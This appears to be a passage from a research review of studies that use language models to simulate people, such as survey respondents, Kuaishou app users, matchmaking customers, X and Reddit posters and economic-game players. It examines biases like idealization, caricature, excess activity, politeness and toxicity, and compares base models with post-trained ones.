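In the mega-study, twins resembled the model's default answers more than they resembled the people they simulated. Park and colleagues repeated this test on 200 participants, measuring exact agreement instead of distance and using a simulation with an empty persona as the default. Demographic simulations again agreed more with the default (75 per cent) than with the person (61 per cent), but the combined simulations agreed more with the person (73 per cent) than with the default (64 per cent). When the combined simulations departed from the default answer, they matched the person about two thirds of the time, so most departures were improvements.

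They also passed the test for stereotyping, but narrowly. The combined simulations agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with a demographic simulation of that person 69 per cent of the time. Simulations built from the interview or the survey answers alone agreed slightly more with the demographic simulation than with the person. People's own answers two weeks later agreed with the demographic simulation only 60 per cent of the time, so even the best simulations relied too heavily on demographics.

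The simulations had almost no partisan lean. On 92 questions related to ideology, the demographic simulations were on average 0.03 standard deviations too liberal, and the combined ones were 0.01 too conservative. This is compatible with the caricature described above, because exaggerating liberals and conservatives in opposite directions leaves the average unchanged.

The survey also includes questions about whether most people are trustworthy, fair and helpful, so it can be used to check the mega-study's finding that twins' answers show too favorable a view of others. Park and colleagues combined the answers to these questions into an index from −1 (worst view of others) to 1 (best).

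| | View of other people |
|---|---|
| Participants | −0.16 |
| Demographic profile | −0.02 |
| Paragraph the person wrote | +0.08 |
| Survey answers | +0.12 |
| Interview | −0.24 |
| Interview and survey answers | −0.05 |

Participants were slightly wary of others, but simulations built from survey answers or from a self-written paragraph were slightly trusting. A pull towards the middle of the scale cannot explain a shift past the midpoint, and the result supports the mega-study's evidence of moral idealization. The interview simulations, however, were more wary than the participants. Details of arrests, debts and illnesses in the interviews may have led the model to portray people as less trusting, though the researchers did not test this. All the simulations also had less confidence in institutions than the participants did, so the model did not make people more positive about everything.

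### Economic games

Richer material did not help with the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated choices differed from the real ones by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, with no significant differences between the types of simulation. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone in each game would give an error of 0.28, so none of the prompted simulations did meaningfully better. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

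The simulations also did not predict who would be more generous than whom. Within each game, the combined simulations' choices had a correlation of only 0.11 with people's choices, compared with 0.44 between people's own choices in the two waves. The transcripts contained few clues to how people would play. Opus 5.5 checked 200 of them and found none that stated this, and it found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5 per cent of cases.

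To measure hyper-rationality, Park and colleagues first identified the choice in each game that would earn a player the most, given how the participants actually played. For the first player in the trust game it is to send everything, and in the other games it is to keep all the money or betray the other player. The researchers then compared the average simulated choice with the average human one:

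hyper-rationality = (1/5) Σ max(0, excess towards the most profitable choice)

The score counts an error in the unprofitable direction as zero. The combined simulations scored 0.043. Scoring people's second-wave choices against their first-wave choices gave 0.013, so a score of that size can arise without any simulation.

| Average choice | Most profitable | People | Empty persona | Demographic profile | Interview and survey |
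|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money sent in the trust game | 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Share contributed in the public-goods game | 0 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Share cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

The score counts as evidence of rational rather than moral idealization because of the public-goods game. A morally idealized player would contribute more than real people do, but the simulated players contributed less, which left them with more money. The gap in this game was 0.18. Divided by five, that is 0.036, which is most of the combined simulations' 0.043.

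But the other games don't suggest that the simulated players calculate better than people. They gave up money by sending too little in the trust game and cooperating too often in the prisoner's dilemma, and the score ignores these losses. A simpler explanation is that the model tends to split the money in half. The empty persona supports this explanation. Without any information about the person, the model sends half its money in the trust game and puts half into the common pot, and richer material hardly changes these amounts. Whether this default looks selfish or merely timid depends on the rules of the game. It is weaker evidence of rational idealization than the twins' near-perfect knowledge of hidden fees.

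Self-reports did correct the model's default in the prisoner's dilemma, lowering the cooperation rate from 98 to 70 per cent. If errors in both directions count, the combined simulations closed 42 per cent of the gap between the demographic simulations and people, and this game accounted for almost all of that improvement.

Fine-tuning changed the model's errors but left its hyper-rationality score almost unchanged, at 0.044. The fine-tuned model sent 90 per cent of the money in the trust game and contributed 90 per cent to the common pot, both much more than people did. The researchers describe this as a pro-social distortion. But sending more money in the trust game is profitable, and the model's excess of 0.22 there, divided by five, accounts for the whole score. The same score can therefore result from keeping too much in one game or trusting too much in another.

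People contributed well over half, and the fine-tuned model contributed even more. This looks like moral idealization, but the model may instead have learned to give the most typical answer. It made nearly the same choices for everyone, which lowered its average error to 0.24 but removed the differences between generous and selfish players. The version trained with demographic profiles made identical choices for everyone and sent all the money in the trust game.

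### Whose picture of the person?

People who describe themselves to a friendly interviewer may present themselves as more patient, principled or hard-working than they are. A model that treats these descriptions as accurate would then produce an idealized simulation even if it had no bias of its own. Park and colleagues suggest that a related possible explanation for the game results is that interviews show people's self-understanding and stated values but not how these translate into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

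The survey and personality tests cannot detect this kind of idealization because they also rely on self-reports. If someone exaggerates how conscientious they are in both the interview and the questionnaire, a simulation that repeats the exaggeration counts as accurate. The retest doesn't help, since people can flatter themselves the same way both times. High accuracy on such questions shows that a simulation matches what people say about themselves.

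The games are the only part of the study with real money at stake, and their results do not suggest that self-flattery made the simulations too generous. When interviews and survey answers were added, the simulations contributed the same amount to the common pot and cooperated less often in the prisoner's dilemma. The interviews also lowered the simulations' opinion of other people. But the games cover a narrow range of behaviour, and a person's flattering account of their diet or temper would probably not affect how a model plays the games.

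Another limit is that the main results come from one closed model, Opus 5.5, whose behaviour could change with an update. The accuracy does not seem unique to that model, since GPT-6.1 Sol matched it on the survey for 50 participants. The distortions may vary more between models, since GPT-4o and Opus 5.5 differed in spread. The interviews were also all in English, and the sample was somewhat more educated and more Democratic than the country. Predictions were about 4 percentage points less accurate for participants who did not return for the second wave, but richer material improved them by nearly the same amount.

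Several of the researchers also have a financial interest in simulation companies. Three founded Simile, Willer holds equity in it, and Kamphorst co-founded another, Prior Foundry. The data collection and first analyses predate both companies, but the revisions do not. The revised paper is nevertheless more cautious than the publicity for the first version. It says the findings do not establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones, and it suggests supplementing what people say about themselves with records of what they do, such as their everyday computer use.

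## App users simulated from three months of behaviour logs

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniBehavior, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing models. It is built from the logs of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 400 million daily users, so it draws on what people did, while most of the simulations so far drew on what people said about themselves. Several of the researchers work for Kuaishou.

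The logs contain 2.12 million interactions by 200 people from 1 September to 30 November 2025. Besides watching and liking videos, people followed live streams, clicked on advertisements, searched, shopped and wrote to customer service. To choose the 200, the researchers sorted users into groups by age, sex, activity and interests, then took the person closest to the centre of each group. The sample is therefore varied, but it favours the most typical member of each group.

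In each of 6,000 tasks, the model received a short demographic profile, part of the person's history and a description of what the person was looking at. It then answered a question about what the person did next. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person would like the video or buy the product. Others asked for the number of seconds watched or the person's next message to customer service.

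The researchers wanted long records from the whole app because people's decisions often build up slowly. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 trace 180 purchases and similar events back through the logs, and checked the results by hand. In 81.8 per cent of cases the trail went through more than one part of the app, and in over 60 per cent it went back more than three days. This suggests that a log of shopping alone would miss a lot, though a plausible trail does not prove that the earlier events caused the purchase.

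### How well the models predicted

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-4.7 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions on videos (F1) | 33.05 | 26.86 | 18.26 |
| Actions in live streams (F1) | 31.70 | 28.97 | 23.84 |
| Actions on advertisements (F1) | 51.16 | 40.34 | 23.19 |
| Shopping actions (F1) | 29.98 | 32.90 | 19.22 |
| Watch time | 64.19 | 64.43 | 62.38 |
| Messages to customer service | 57.21 | 55.25 | 45.74 |
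| Average | 44.55 | 41.46 | 32.11 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average of the 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Human annotators averaged 56.11. They were predicting strangers' behaviour, so their score is not a ceiling in the way that retest agreement is.

The average of 44.55 combines three kinds of score, so it is not the percentage of answers the model got right. F1 is calculated as it was for the simulated legislators' votes, but only for the yes answers. The watch-time score falls as the error grows relative to the length of the video. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the simulated messages on how well they matched the real ones.

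F1 scores are low partly because users rarely act. On the video questions, the answer was yes in about 9 per cent of cases. Answering yes at random 9 per cent of the time would score about 9, and answering yes every time would score about 16. The annotators scored 50.21 on these questions, so the logs contain useful clues that the models missed.

For 66 people with very long records, Chen and colleagues increased the history given to the models from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but performance did not consistently improve. Replacing the recent history with a running summary of the whole record raised Qwen3-235B's average F1 from 21.13 to 24.27. Retrieving the 100 past situations most similar to the current one lowered the average to 20.38.

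The models did use the individual record, however. In one test, Qwen models received the person's own history, no history, or another user's history. The measure was AUC, the probability that the model rates a case where the person acted as more likely than one where the person did not. Guessing gives 0.5.

| History in the prompt | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| None | 0.52 | 0.12 |
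| Another user's | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Without the right history, the models barely did better than chance, even though they still had the profile and the item description. Similarly, when twins in the mega-study were reassigned to other people, the little they predicted about individuals disappeared. But part of the gain from the right history may arise because some people like many videos and others almost none. A model could use that difference to improve its AUC without capturing anyone's tastes.

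### Too many likes

Chen and colleagues conclude that models turn users into a "positive average person", and describe three biases. The first is hyper-activity, meaning that all the models predicted actions more often than people took them. The main text reports that real users acted in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, while an appendix gives 7 to 15 per cent, depending on the part of the app. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated users' actions "by 40-60%".

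The researchers do not define that figure, and OmniBehavior's website repeats it without explanation. If it is relative, a real rate of 10 per cent became 14 to 16 per cent in the simulation. If it means percentage points, the rate became 50 to 70 per cent. The video scores fit the second reading somewhat better. Saying yes at random to 15 per cent of the video questions would give an F1 of about 11, and saying yes to 60 per cent would give about 16. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 15.5. A model that said yes less often but chose better could get the same score, so this is not proof. The data and evaluation code have been public on Hugging Face since May 2026, so anyone can check.

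Whichever reading is right, predicting too many likes need not be idealization. Liking a video isn't a virtue, and buying more from advertisements is hardly a sign of good judgement. The model may instead be making a *base-rate error*, which means misjudging how common something is. It may have no bias towards virtue or rationality and simply fail to account for people scrolling past nearly everything.

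In a yes-or-no prediction task, a "positive" case is one where the event happened, whether or not the event is pleasant. The 22 actions in the logs include disliking a video, unfollowing its author and reporting a live stream. A model that predicts too many likes and too few dislikes idealizes the user, while one that predicts too many of both overpredicts actions in general. The published comparison combines the actions within each part of the app, so readers can't use it to tell these errors apart.

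Some evidence favours the base-rate explanation. On the video questions, human annotators predicted 64.31 per cent of the actions that users really took, and 43.24 per cent of their predictions were correct. They must therefore have predicted about one and a half times as many actions as users took. If the "40-60%" is relative, the models were no more hyper-active than the annotators. Discussions with the annotators suggested that most of their errors had a cause unrelated to politeness or training, which was that the relevant evidence was sparse and scattered through a long history.

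Individual cases also look like ordinary mistakes. Seven of the 11 models predicted that a young man would like a five-second beach video. He did not, and the prompt stated that the video had only 69 likes from 2,567 views, under 3%. Nine models predicted that a man over 50 would add a bag of flour to his cart, although he had reached it from his list of orders and so had perhaps already bought it. The prompt had told the models to allow for lack of interest, hesitation and skipping. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the bias, so the examples do not show how common such errors are.

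F1 does little to reward a simulator for predicting fewer actions. A simulator that liked every video would score higher than one that liked as many videos as real people do but chose them at random. To learn how active simulated users are, researchers need to compare their action rates directly with those of real users.

### Can training or a prompt correct the excess?

Largely the same team later tried to remove the excess through training. In *OmniSimulator*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) took logs from 200 other Kuaishou users and had a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, reason about each situation in fixed steps. The steps covered the user's profile, recent interests and mood, how well the item suited them, and whether the decision looked deliberate or random. The researchers kept only the reasoning that led to the right answer and trained small models to reproduce it.

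This raised Qwen3-8B's average from 30.82 to 41.40, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5. F1 rose from 17.29 to 30.24 on videos and from 22.96 to 40.97 on advertisements, while the model predicted fewer actions. The OmniSimulator paper attributes many of the original errors to "an overly optimistic behavioral prior". A prior is a model's estimate before it uses information about the particular case, so this is close to a base-rate explanation despite the word "optimistic".

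Training on the correct answers alone, without the reasoning, raised the average only to 31.62. This is some evidence against a base-rate error, which should be easy to correct by showing the model how often people act. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because a model can learn the right rate and still have a low F1 if it cannot predict which videos a person will like. The training examples may not have shown the right rate either, because the researchers discarded about a quarter of the original examples when the larger model never reached the right answer, and most of them were difficult yes-or-no questions.

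*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) examines which customers a model portrays as more enthusiastic than they were, using 2,790 real conversations between a sales chatbot and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a model wrote the customer's next message from the conversation so far. Another model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

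Simulated messages were 0.40 steps too engaged for customers who did not buy, but only 0.09 steps too engaged for those who did. Non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1 per cent of their real messages but 13.5 per cent of their simulated ones, and weighed up a purchase in 21.9 per cent of the real messages but 40.1 per cent of the simulated ones. The simulation produced almost no purchases that had not really happened.

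The simulator did not know who would buy. Any forecaster in that position will tend to overestimate engagement among people who leave and underestimate it among people who buy, even if its average prediction is right. This could produce the difference between buyers and non-buyers that Liang Chen treats as the main failure. But not knowing who would buy cannot explain why the error was positive in both groups, which shows a general tendency to overestimate engagement.

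Adding an instruction that the customer might be uninterested or impatient cut the average error to about a fifth. The difference between the groups stayed nearly the same, because the simulated buyers were now too reluctant. So a prompt could largely correct the overall bias, but it could not tell the model who would leave. Prompting does not always correct the bias either. The OmniBehavior prompt contained a similar reminder, and every model still predicted too many actions.

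### Users who resemble one another

The second bias is that simulated users are hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues described each user by 17 rates, such as how often the person liked or shared something. They measured how far these rates moved between the first and second halves of a person's history, and how far they differed between people:

ratio = distance within a person / distance between people

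The ratio was about 0.29 for real users, so they differed from one another more than three times as much as they differed from themselves. For simulated users it was between 0.7 and 0.87, so it would be hard to match the two halves of a simulated user's history if they were unlabelled.

This differs from a low spread ratio. The ratio rises if simulated people become more alike, which is flattening, but also if each one becomes less consistent over time. Random variation adds to both distances and pushes the ratio towards 1. Sharing 6,000 tasks among 200 users leaves only 30 each, and rates based on so few predictions vary much more by chance than rates based on thousands of real events. So the comparison is fair only if the real and simulated rates are based on similar numbers of events.

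### Politer complaints

The third bias, which Chen and colleagues call utopian, is better evidence of moral idealization because it concerns how people treat others. Real customers often wrote negative messages to customer service, while the simulated messages were mostly neutral or positive. The simulated customers also scored higher on all five measures of polite style: polite words, softened requests, avoiding blame, controlling emotion and helping the other person save face. Their typical phrases were "Could you" and "May I ask", whereas real customers wrote about refunds, fakes and missing items, and told the shop to hurry up. (Tests of customer-service agents have found similar politeness in simulated customers.)

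The size of the gap depends on the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, labelled each message −1, 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues describe −1 as extremely negative, but their instructions to the model also assign −1 to urging and questioning, so a customer who only wrote "Hurry up" could count as extremely negative. The OmniSimulator team later found that two other models largely agreed with Claude's scores for how well messages matched the real ones, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.85, but this check did not cover the sentiment labels.

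Before the comparison, the researchers had Qwen3-235B remove interactions it flagged as harmful, such as hate speech and violent content. If this removed the most abusive customer messages, real customers were ruder than those in the data, and the measured gap is too small. But it would also have removed abuse from the histories the models had to imitate, which may have made the simulations politer.

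The models can write angry complaints. In one conversation, a woman whose electric comb had not arrived had already threatened to get the shop fined. Her next message only asked whether the comb had still not shipped since 22 September. Nine of the 11 models had her threaten or mention a complaint, and GPT-4o had her ask whether the staff were pretending to be deaf. Only Gemini 3 Flash began with "Sorry". Most simulations were harsher than her real message, probably because the prompt included her earlier threat. This is one example, but it suggests that a hostile conversation can override the models' default politeness.

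Chen and colleagues attribute the polite tone to alignment, which is part of post-training, but they evaluated no base models and so did not test this. They suggest that the simulated users are similar because common patterns in the original training text outweigh individual habits, but they did not test that either. Running a base model on the same logs would help to separate the causes. If it wrote ruder complaints but predicted just as many likes, post-training would explain the politeness but not the excess activity. Other researchers have compared base and post-trained models in this way for players in economic games.

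## Social media users simulated from their own posts

Simulated customers on Kuaishou complained more politely than the real ones. But simulations of people who argue about politics online can be more partisan, and sometimes ruder, than the people they imitate.

### What counts as a caricature

Because free text has no rating scale on which answers could shift toward the extremes, *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines caricature by two conditions. The simulated text must be distinguishable from the model's default output, which the paper calls individuation, and it must exaggerate the persona's defining traits at the expense of the topic. Individuation alone is not a fault, since different people write differently.

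To measure both, they had GPT-4 write 100 texts in each of three ways: as the persona on a topic, as an unspecified "person" on the same topic, and as the persona with no topic. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the first kind from the second. The individuation score is the classifier's accuracy on unseen texts, and a score of 50 per cent means the persona made no detectable difference.

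For exaggeration, they found the words that distinguish the persona's topic-free texts from the default texts on the topic. They represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning in context, and subtracted the average topic vector from the average persona vector. This gives an axis that runs from topic to persona. If *c* is a set of texts' average cosine similarity to the axis, then

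exaggeration = [*c*(persona on topic) − *c*(topic only)] / [*c*(persona only) − *c*(topic only)]

A score of 0 means the persona's comments are as much about the topic as anyone's, and a score of 1 means they read as if there were no topic. For example, when GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it wrote mostly about identity.

The classifier distinguished each of the 14 specific personas from the unspecified "person" better than chance. In simulated forum comments, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health. A low exaggeration score does not rule out stereotypes, since simulated women scored low but, with no topic set, wrote comments such as a happy review of a vacuum cleaner.

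These scores compare the model's outputs only with its other outputs. They show that the text emphasizes the persona at the expense of the topic, but not whether real members of the group write that way. Researchers need a particular person's own writing to establish that a simulation caricatures that person.

### Replies to political posts on X

For *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) selected 1,186 users of X (formerly Twitter) with at least 50 earlier posts each. The users came from a public dataset of 21 million interactions on the platform about the 2024 American presidential election. Six models then replied to the same posts that these users had answered. The six were a larger and a smaller model from each of three developers: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, two Mistral models, and DeepSeek V3 and V2.

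Each model received two prompts. One gave only the user's political leaning, as a number from −1 (Democratic) to 1 (Republican). The other instead gave the person's username, biography and 30 of their posts. A classifier labelled every real and simulated reply as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

When DeepSeek was given only users' political leaning, about 45 per cent of its replies for Republican users were pro-Republican. When it was also given the users' posts, the figure rose to 95 per cent. But for users whose own posts were mostly neutral or balanced, adding the posts reduced the share of neutral replies from 71 to 13 per cent.

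The study's supplement allows a wider comparison. In each cell below, the first figure is for the leaning alone and the second is for the person's posts.

| | Neutral replies | Democratic replies with an emoji | Democratic replies with a hashtag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 48% | 13% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30% → 36% | 15% → 32% | 35% → 13% |
| Gemma 3 | 38% → 18% | 11% → 63% | 51% → 32% |
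| Mistral, larger | 57% → 13% | 26% → 51% | 34% → 51% |
| Mistral, smaller | 27% → 7% | 87% → 81% | 80% → 82% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% → 8% | 39% → 66% | 83% → 71% |
| DeepSeek V2 | 44% → 13% | 39% → 59% | 70% → 66% |

Nearly half of the real replies took no explicit side. When given the users' posts, five of the six models lost most of this neutrality, and five used more emojis. All six models overused hashtags when given only the user's political leaning, but adding the posts reduced this excess in four of them. The excess hashtags therefore seem to come from the models' default picture of a partisan on X, which real examples partly correct.

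Nudo and colleagues conclude that the models caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, but the counts of partisan replies suggest the opposite. When the prompt included the users' posts, every model wrote more than twice as many pro-Democratic replies as the real users did, and fewer pro-Republican ones. The simulated Republicans could still be more exaggerated within each reply, but reply counts don't measure that.

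In one example, someone wrote a post scolding people who refused to vote for Joe Biden, and the real user replied that voting for him would make people lose their rights. Gemma's simulated reply took the user's political side, attacking "the radical left" and "Sleepy Joe", but it began with "Exactly!", as if the user agreed with the post.

### More toxic than the person's own posts

The researchers measured rudeness with Perspective API, a widely used classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to drive someone out of a discussion. They counted replies scoring above 0.6 as toxic, which included about 5 per cent of the real replies. When the prompt gave only the user's leaning, all six models wrote few toxic replies. Adding the user's posts raised the share of toxic replies, and Google's two models exceeded the human rate.

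Average rates could hide errors about individuals, so the researchers also ranked each simulated reply against the 30 posts in its prompt:

percentile = share of the person's 30 posts that are no more toxic than the reply

If a new reply were drawn from the same range of toxicity as the user's old posts in the prompt, it would be equally likely to fall at any percentile of those posts, with an average near the 50th. For most models, the simulated replies centred above that, and those from the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models were clearly shifted upward. The replies from Google's models were spread fairly evenly, as faithful imitations would be, except for a sharp peak at the 100th percentile, where a reply is at least as toxic as anything in the prompt.

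This explains how a model can overshoot most users without exceeding the 5 per cent rate. If someone is always mild, a slightly sharper reply ranks high among their posts but still scores far below 0.6. However, the comparison ranks only the simulated replies. People may be ruder when they answer a provocative post than they usually are, in which case their real replies would also rank above the middle and some of the apparent exaggeration would be accurate.

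*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) reports that less agreeable Reddit users wrote more toxic comments, with a correlation between agreeableness and toxicity of −0.18. Among the simulated users, the correlation was −0.32. The simulated users are caricatures in that their toxicity is too closely tied to their disagreeableness, just as opinions in survey simulations are too closely tied to ideology.

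### How a classifier recognizes simulated replies

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tested whether software could tell simulated replies from real ones. Nine open models wrote one-sentence replies in the style of users of X and Reddit, and of groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. The study replaced the human judge of Turing's original test with BERT, a small language model trained for the task. An accuracy of 50 per cent would be no better than chance.

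When the prompt contained only a written description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time. The description made the simulated replies hardly more realistic than giving no information about the user. Adding ten of the person's replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, and retrieving relevant older posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Choosing the most human-looking of 20 candidate replies usually lowered it by 5 to 10 more. The study's headline figure of 70 to 80 per cent is therefore the classifier's accuracy after considerable effort to make the simulations realistic.

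Base models were harder to detect than models trained to follow instructions, which agrees with the broader finding that post-training makes models less human-like. A 70-billion-parameter model was no harder to detect than much smaller ones.

Emotional tone remained the clearest marker of model-written text. A second classifier, built on interpretable features, relied heavily on toxicity. After the improvements, hashtags and emojis mattered less on X, but toxicity became relatively more important there and on Reddit. Positive-emotion words also still distinguished some models from people.

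These importance scores do not show whether the models were too harsh or too gentle, but *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the first study, states that models, especially those built as assistants, "use considerably less toxic language than humans". In the paper's own experiment, 203 people compared real Reddit discussions with ones written by Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o, and identified the real one 61 per cent of the time. The most successful participants often said the simulated discussions lacked sarcasm, irony or humour, and some mentioned excessive politeness.

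But the models in that experiment had no personas and no users' posts to imitate, so their gentle tone is their default. It is less certain that models still write too gently after seeing ten of a person's replies, because toxicity would help a classifier just as much if the models' replies had become too harsh.

A simulated reply can also pass for human without resembling the person it simulates. In Pagan and colleagues' study, the prompts that best evaded detection produced replies that were less similar in meaning to what the users had really written. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20, where 1 means identical in meaning.

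### Polarization written into the persona

Exaggeration can also come from how researchers describe a person. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from the 2020 American National Election Studies. They described a respondent as loving any party, politician or group the respondent had rated 90 or more out of 100, and as hating any rated 10 or less. The personas also included party identity, past vote, ideology, demographic traits and interests.

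The simulated respondents then rated both parties again. The gap between their ratings of their own party and the other party was 15 points wider than in the survey. Removing the love and hate statements brought the gap back to the survey value, and removing party identity and past vote as well made it smaller than the survey's.

Some of this exaggeration is already in the wording the model is given. "You love Democrats" does not distinguish a rating of 90 from one of 100. It also more or less gives the model the answer to the question it is then asked, in stronger terms than the respondent used.

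Other forms of hostility depended on party identity. With the full persona, every simulated Democrat and Republican called members of the other party hypocritical, selfish and mean. Removing the love and hate statements barely changed this. The survey had no comparable questions about character, so it is hard to measure how much the simulations exaggerated this hostility, but it is implausible that real people would be unanimous.

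The researchers next placed 500 simulated users on a platform like Twitter, where they could share posts and choose whom to follow. With full personas, almost no users followed a member of the other party. Removing partisan statements from the biographies that other users saw had little effect. Removing them from the private personas as well raised cross-party following towards the 21.5 per cent seen among American state legislators on Twitter. The platform's design was the same throughout, though a researcher could easily have blamed it for the segregation.

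No version of the persona matched every benchmark. Simulated Republicans came close to the legislators' figure when the persona omitted the love and hate statements and party identity. Simulated Democrats came close only when it also omitted their past vote, but simulated feelings towards the parties were then less polarized than in the survey. Legislators are also an odd standard for ordinary voters. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, but three other models produced similar results.

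Michailidis and colleagues suggest salience as the explanation. A survey records people's opinions but not how much they care about them, and the persona turns each answer into a standing instruction. In one test, the researchers told half of the simulated users that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. This did not reduce political polarization. As the political statements disappeared, the users divided more over soccer, though never as sharply as they had over politics.

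### Why a model might soften some people and exaggerate others

Both errors could occur because the model relies on whatever is most salient. Post-training gives a model a polite, even-handed default. If the prompt contains little about the person, the reply mostly reflects that default, so an irritable user sounds mild. If the prompt contains 30 posts about an election, the insults and slogans are the easiest features to copy. The model may overuse them because the prompt doesn't show when the real user is bored, distracted or in a good mood.

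The amount of information in a prompt cannot fully explain exaggeration, and the share of the prompt that concerns one vivid trait may also matter. Bisbee and colleagues' short profiles made simulated partisans too hostile on a rating scale. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews and survey answers that also covered work, health and family weakened the exaggerated link between ideology and opinion. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that longer persona descriptions typically moved larger models' political answers further from their default, but it had no human answers for comparison, so the shift could be either exaggeration or greater accuracy.

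Differences between models cannot explain everything either, because the same simulation can err in both directions. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) recreated discussions from Voat, a forum similar to Reddit. Its simulated opening posts were more toxic than the real ones, averaging 0.116 compared with 0.031, while its simulated comments were less toxic, at 0.161 compared with about 0.2. Real data does not always produce exaggeration, since *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) calibrated its simulated users on real data and reports a general drift towards neutral positions.

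Nudo and colleagues used the same models, users and conversations in both conditions, so the rise in toxicity must come from the prompts. But the prompts differed in several ways. One gave a number, while the other gave a name, a biography and posts, with an instruction to take the tone from them. All the posts came from an election dataset, so a user who wrote mostly about other subjects would still have looked like a partisan who posted only about politics.

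Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, come closest to a design that could separate these causes. They simulated the same users with no information, a biography inferred from their comments, up to 29 of the comments themselves, or both. For Llama 3.1 8B and English-language users of X, the distance in meaning from the real reply fell from 0.615 with no information to 0.513 with the biography and 0.428 with the comments. But replies written without the comments were more than four times too long. A model therefore learns from comments what a reply looks like as well as what the person is like, so a fair test of exaggeration has to hold the form of the reply constant.

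A better experiment would keep the instructions, the number of posts and their length the same, and change only which posts the model sees:

- a random selection of the person's posts on all subjects
- only the person's political posts
- the person's mildest posts
- the person's most toxic posts
- posts by someone else

The researchers would test a base and a post-trained version of each model. They would score the simulated reply and the person's real reply to the same message, and keep the sign of the difference.

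If salience is the cause, the same model should be too mild when given a person's mildest posts and too harsh when given the most toxic ones, and it should exaggerate less with a random selection of posts than with only political ones. If the cause is a difference between models, each should stay too mild or too harsh whatever posts it is given. If the cause is the instruction to imitate the person's tone, rewording it should change the toxicity of the output even when the posts stay the same. Comparing a model's base and post-trained versions would show how much of the mildness comes from post-training.

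## Players in repeated games, predicted before and after post-training

Testing a base model and its post-trained version on the same human decisions is the most direct way to find out whether post-training causes idealization. Shapira and colleagues did this for people playing economic games. They compared 120 pairs of open models from 23 families, ranging from 0.1 to 72 billion parameters. Both models in a pair come from the same developer, so post-training is the main difference between them.

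The models had to predict 10,050 decisions in four kinds of game:

- In bargaining (1,788 decisions), two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that usually loses value each round, and the person accepts or rejects each proposal.
- In persuasion (3,180), a seller recommends a product of uncertain quality in each of 20 rounds, and the person decides whether to buy it.
- In negotiation (1,182), a buyer and a seller alternate price offers, and the person can accept, reject or deal with someone else.
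- In the repeated matrix games (3,900), 195 people played ten rounds each of the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

The players were anonymous, so the models predicting their moves had no information about them except what they had done in the game. Their opponents were also language models, though the players did not know this for certain. People may retaliate less against a courteous model than against another person, so these records may contain less conflict than games between humans would.

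### From token probabilities to a score

The models did not play the games themselves. Each one read the rules and the game up to the point of a decision, and the prompt broke off where the decision word should come next. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers could read off the probabilities of the decision words and rescale them to add up to 1:

p(accept) = P("accept") / [P("accept") + P("reject")]

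For example, if a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, the predicted chance of acceptance is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36), or 0.60. The researchers correlated these predictions with what people did, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. The model in each pair with the higher correlation won the comparison for that game.

| Wins for base : post-trained models | All rounds | First round only | Later rounds |
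|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 : 4 | 32 : 61 | 82 : 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 : 4 | 23 : 30 | 31 : 8 |
| Negotiation | 25 : 1 | 33 : 39 | 56 : 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 : 13 | – | – |

Over all rounds, base models won 213 comparisons and post-trained models won 22. These figures exclude about half of the 480 possible comparisons, because either model put too little probability on the decision words or both models had correlations below 0.3. With no exclusions, base models won 380 to 100, a smaller share but still a clear majority.

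Even the base models were not especially good predictors, and none had a correlation much above 0.5 in any of the repeated games. But some post-trained models did very badly. In bargaining, the correlation for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.39 to −0.27 after post-training, so the post-trained model gave higher chances of acceptance to offers that people tended to reject.

Prompt format does not explain the difference. In the main comparison, base models received plain text and post-trained models received the chat format they were trained on. When both received plain text, base models won 5.0 comparisons for each one they lost, and when both received the chat format, they won 5.3.
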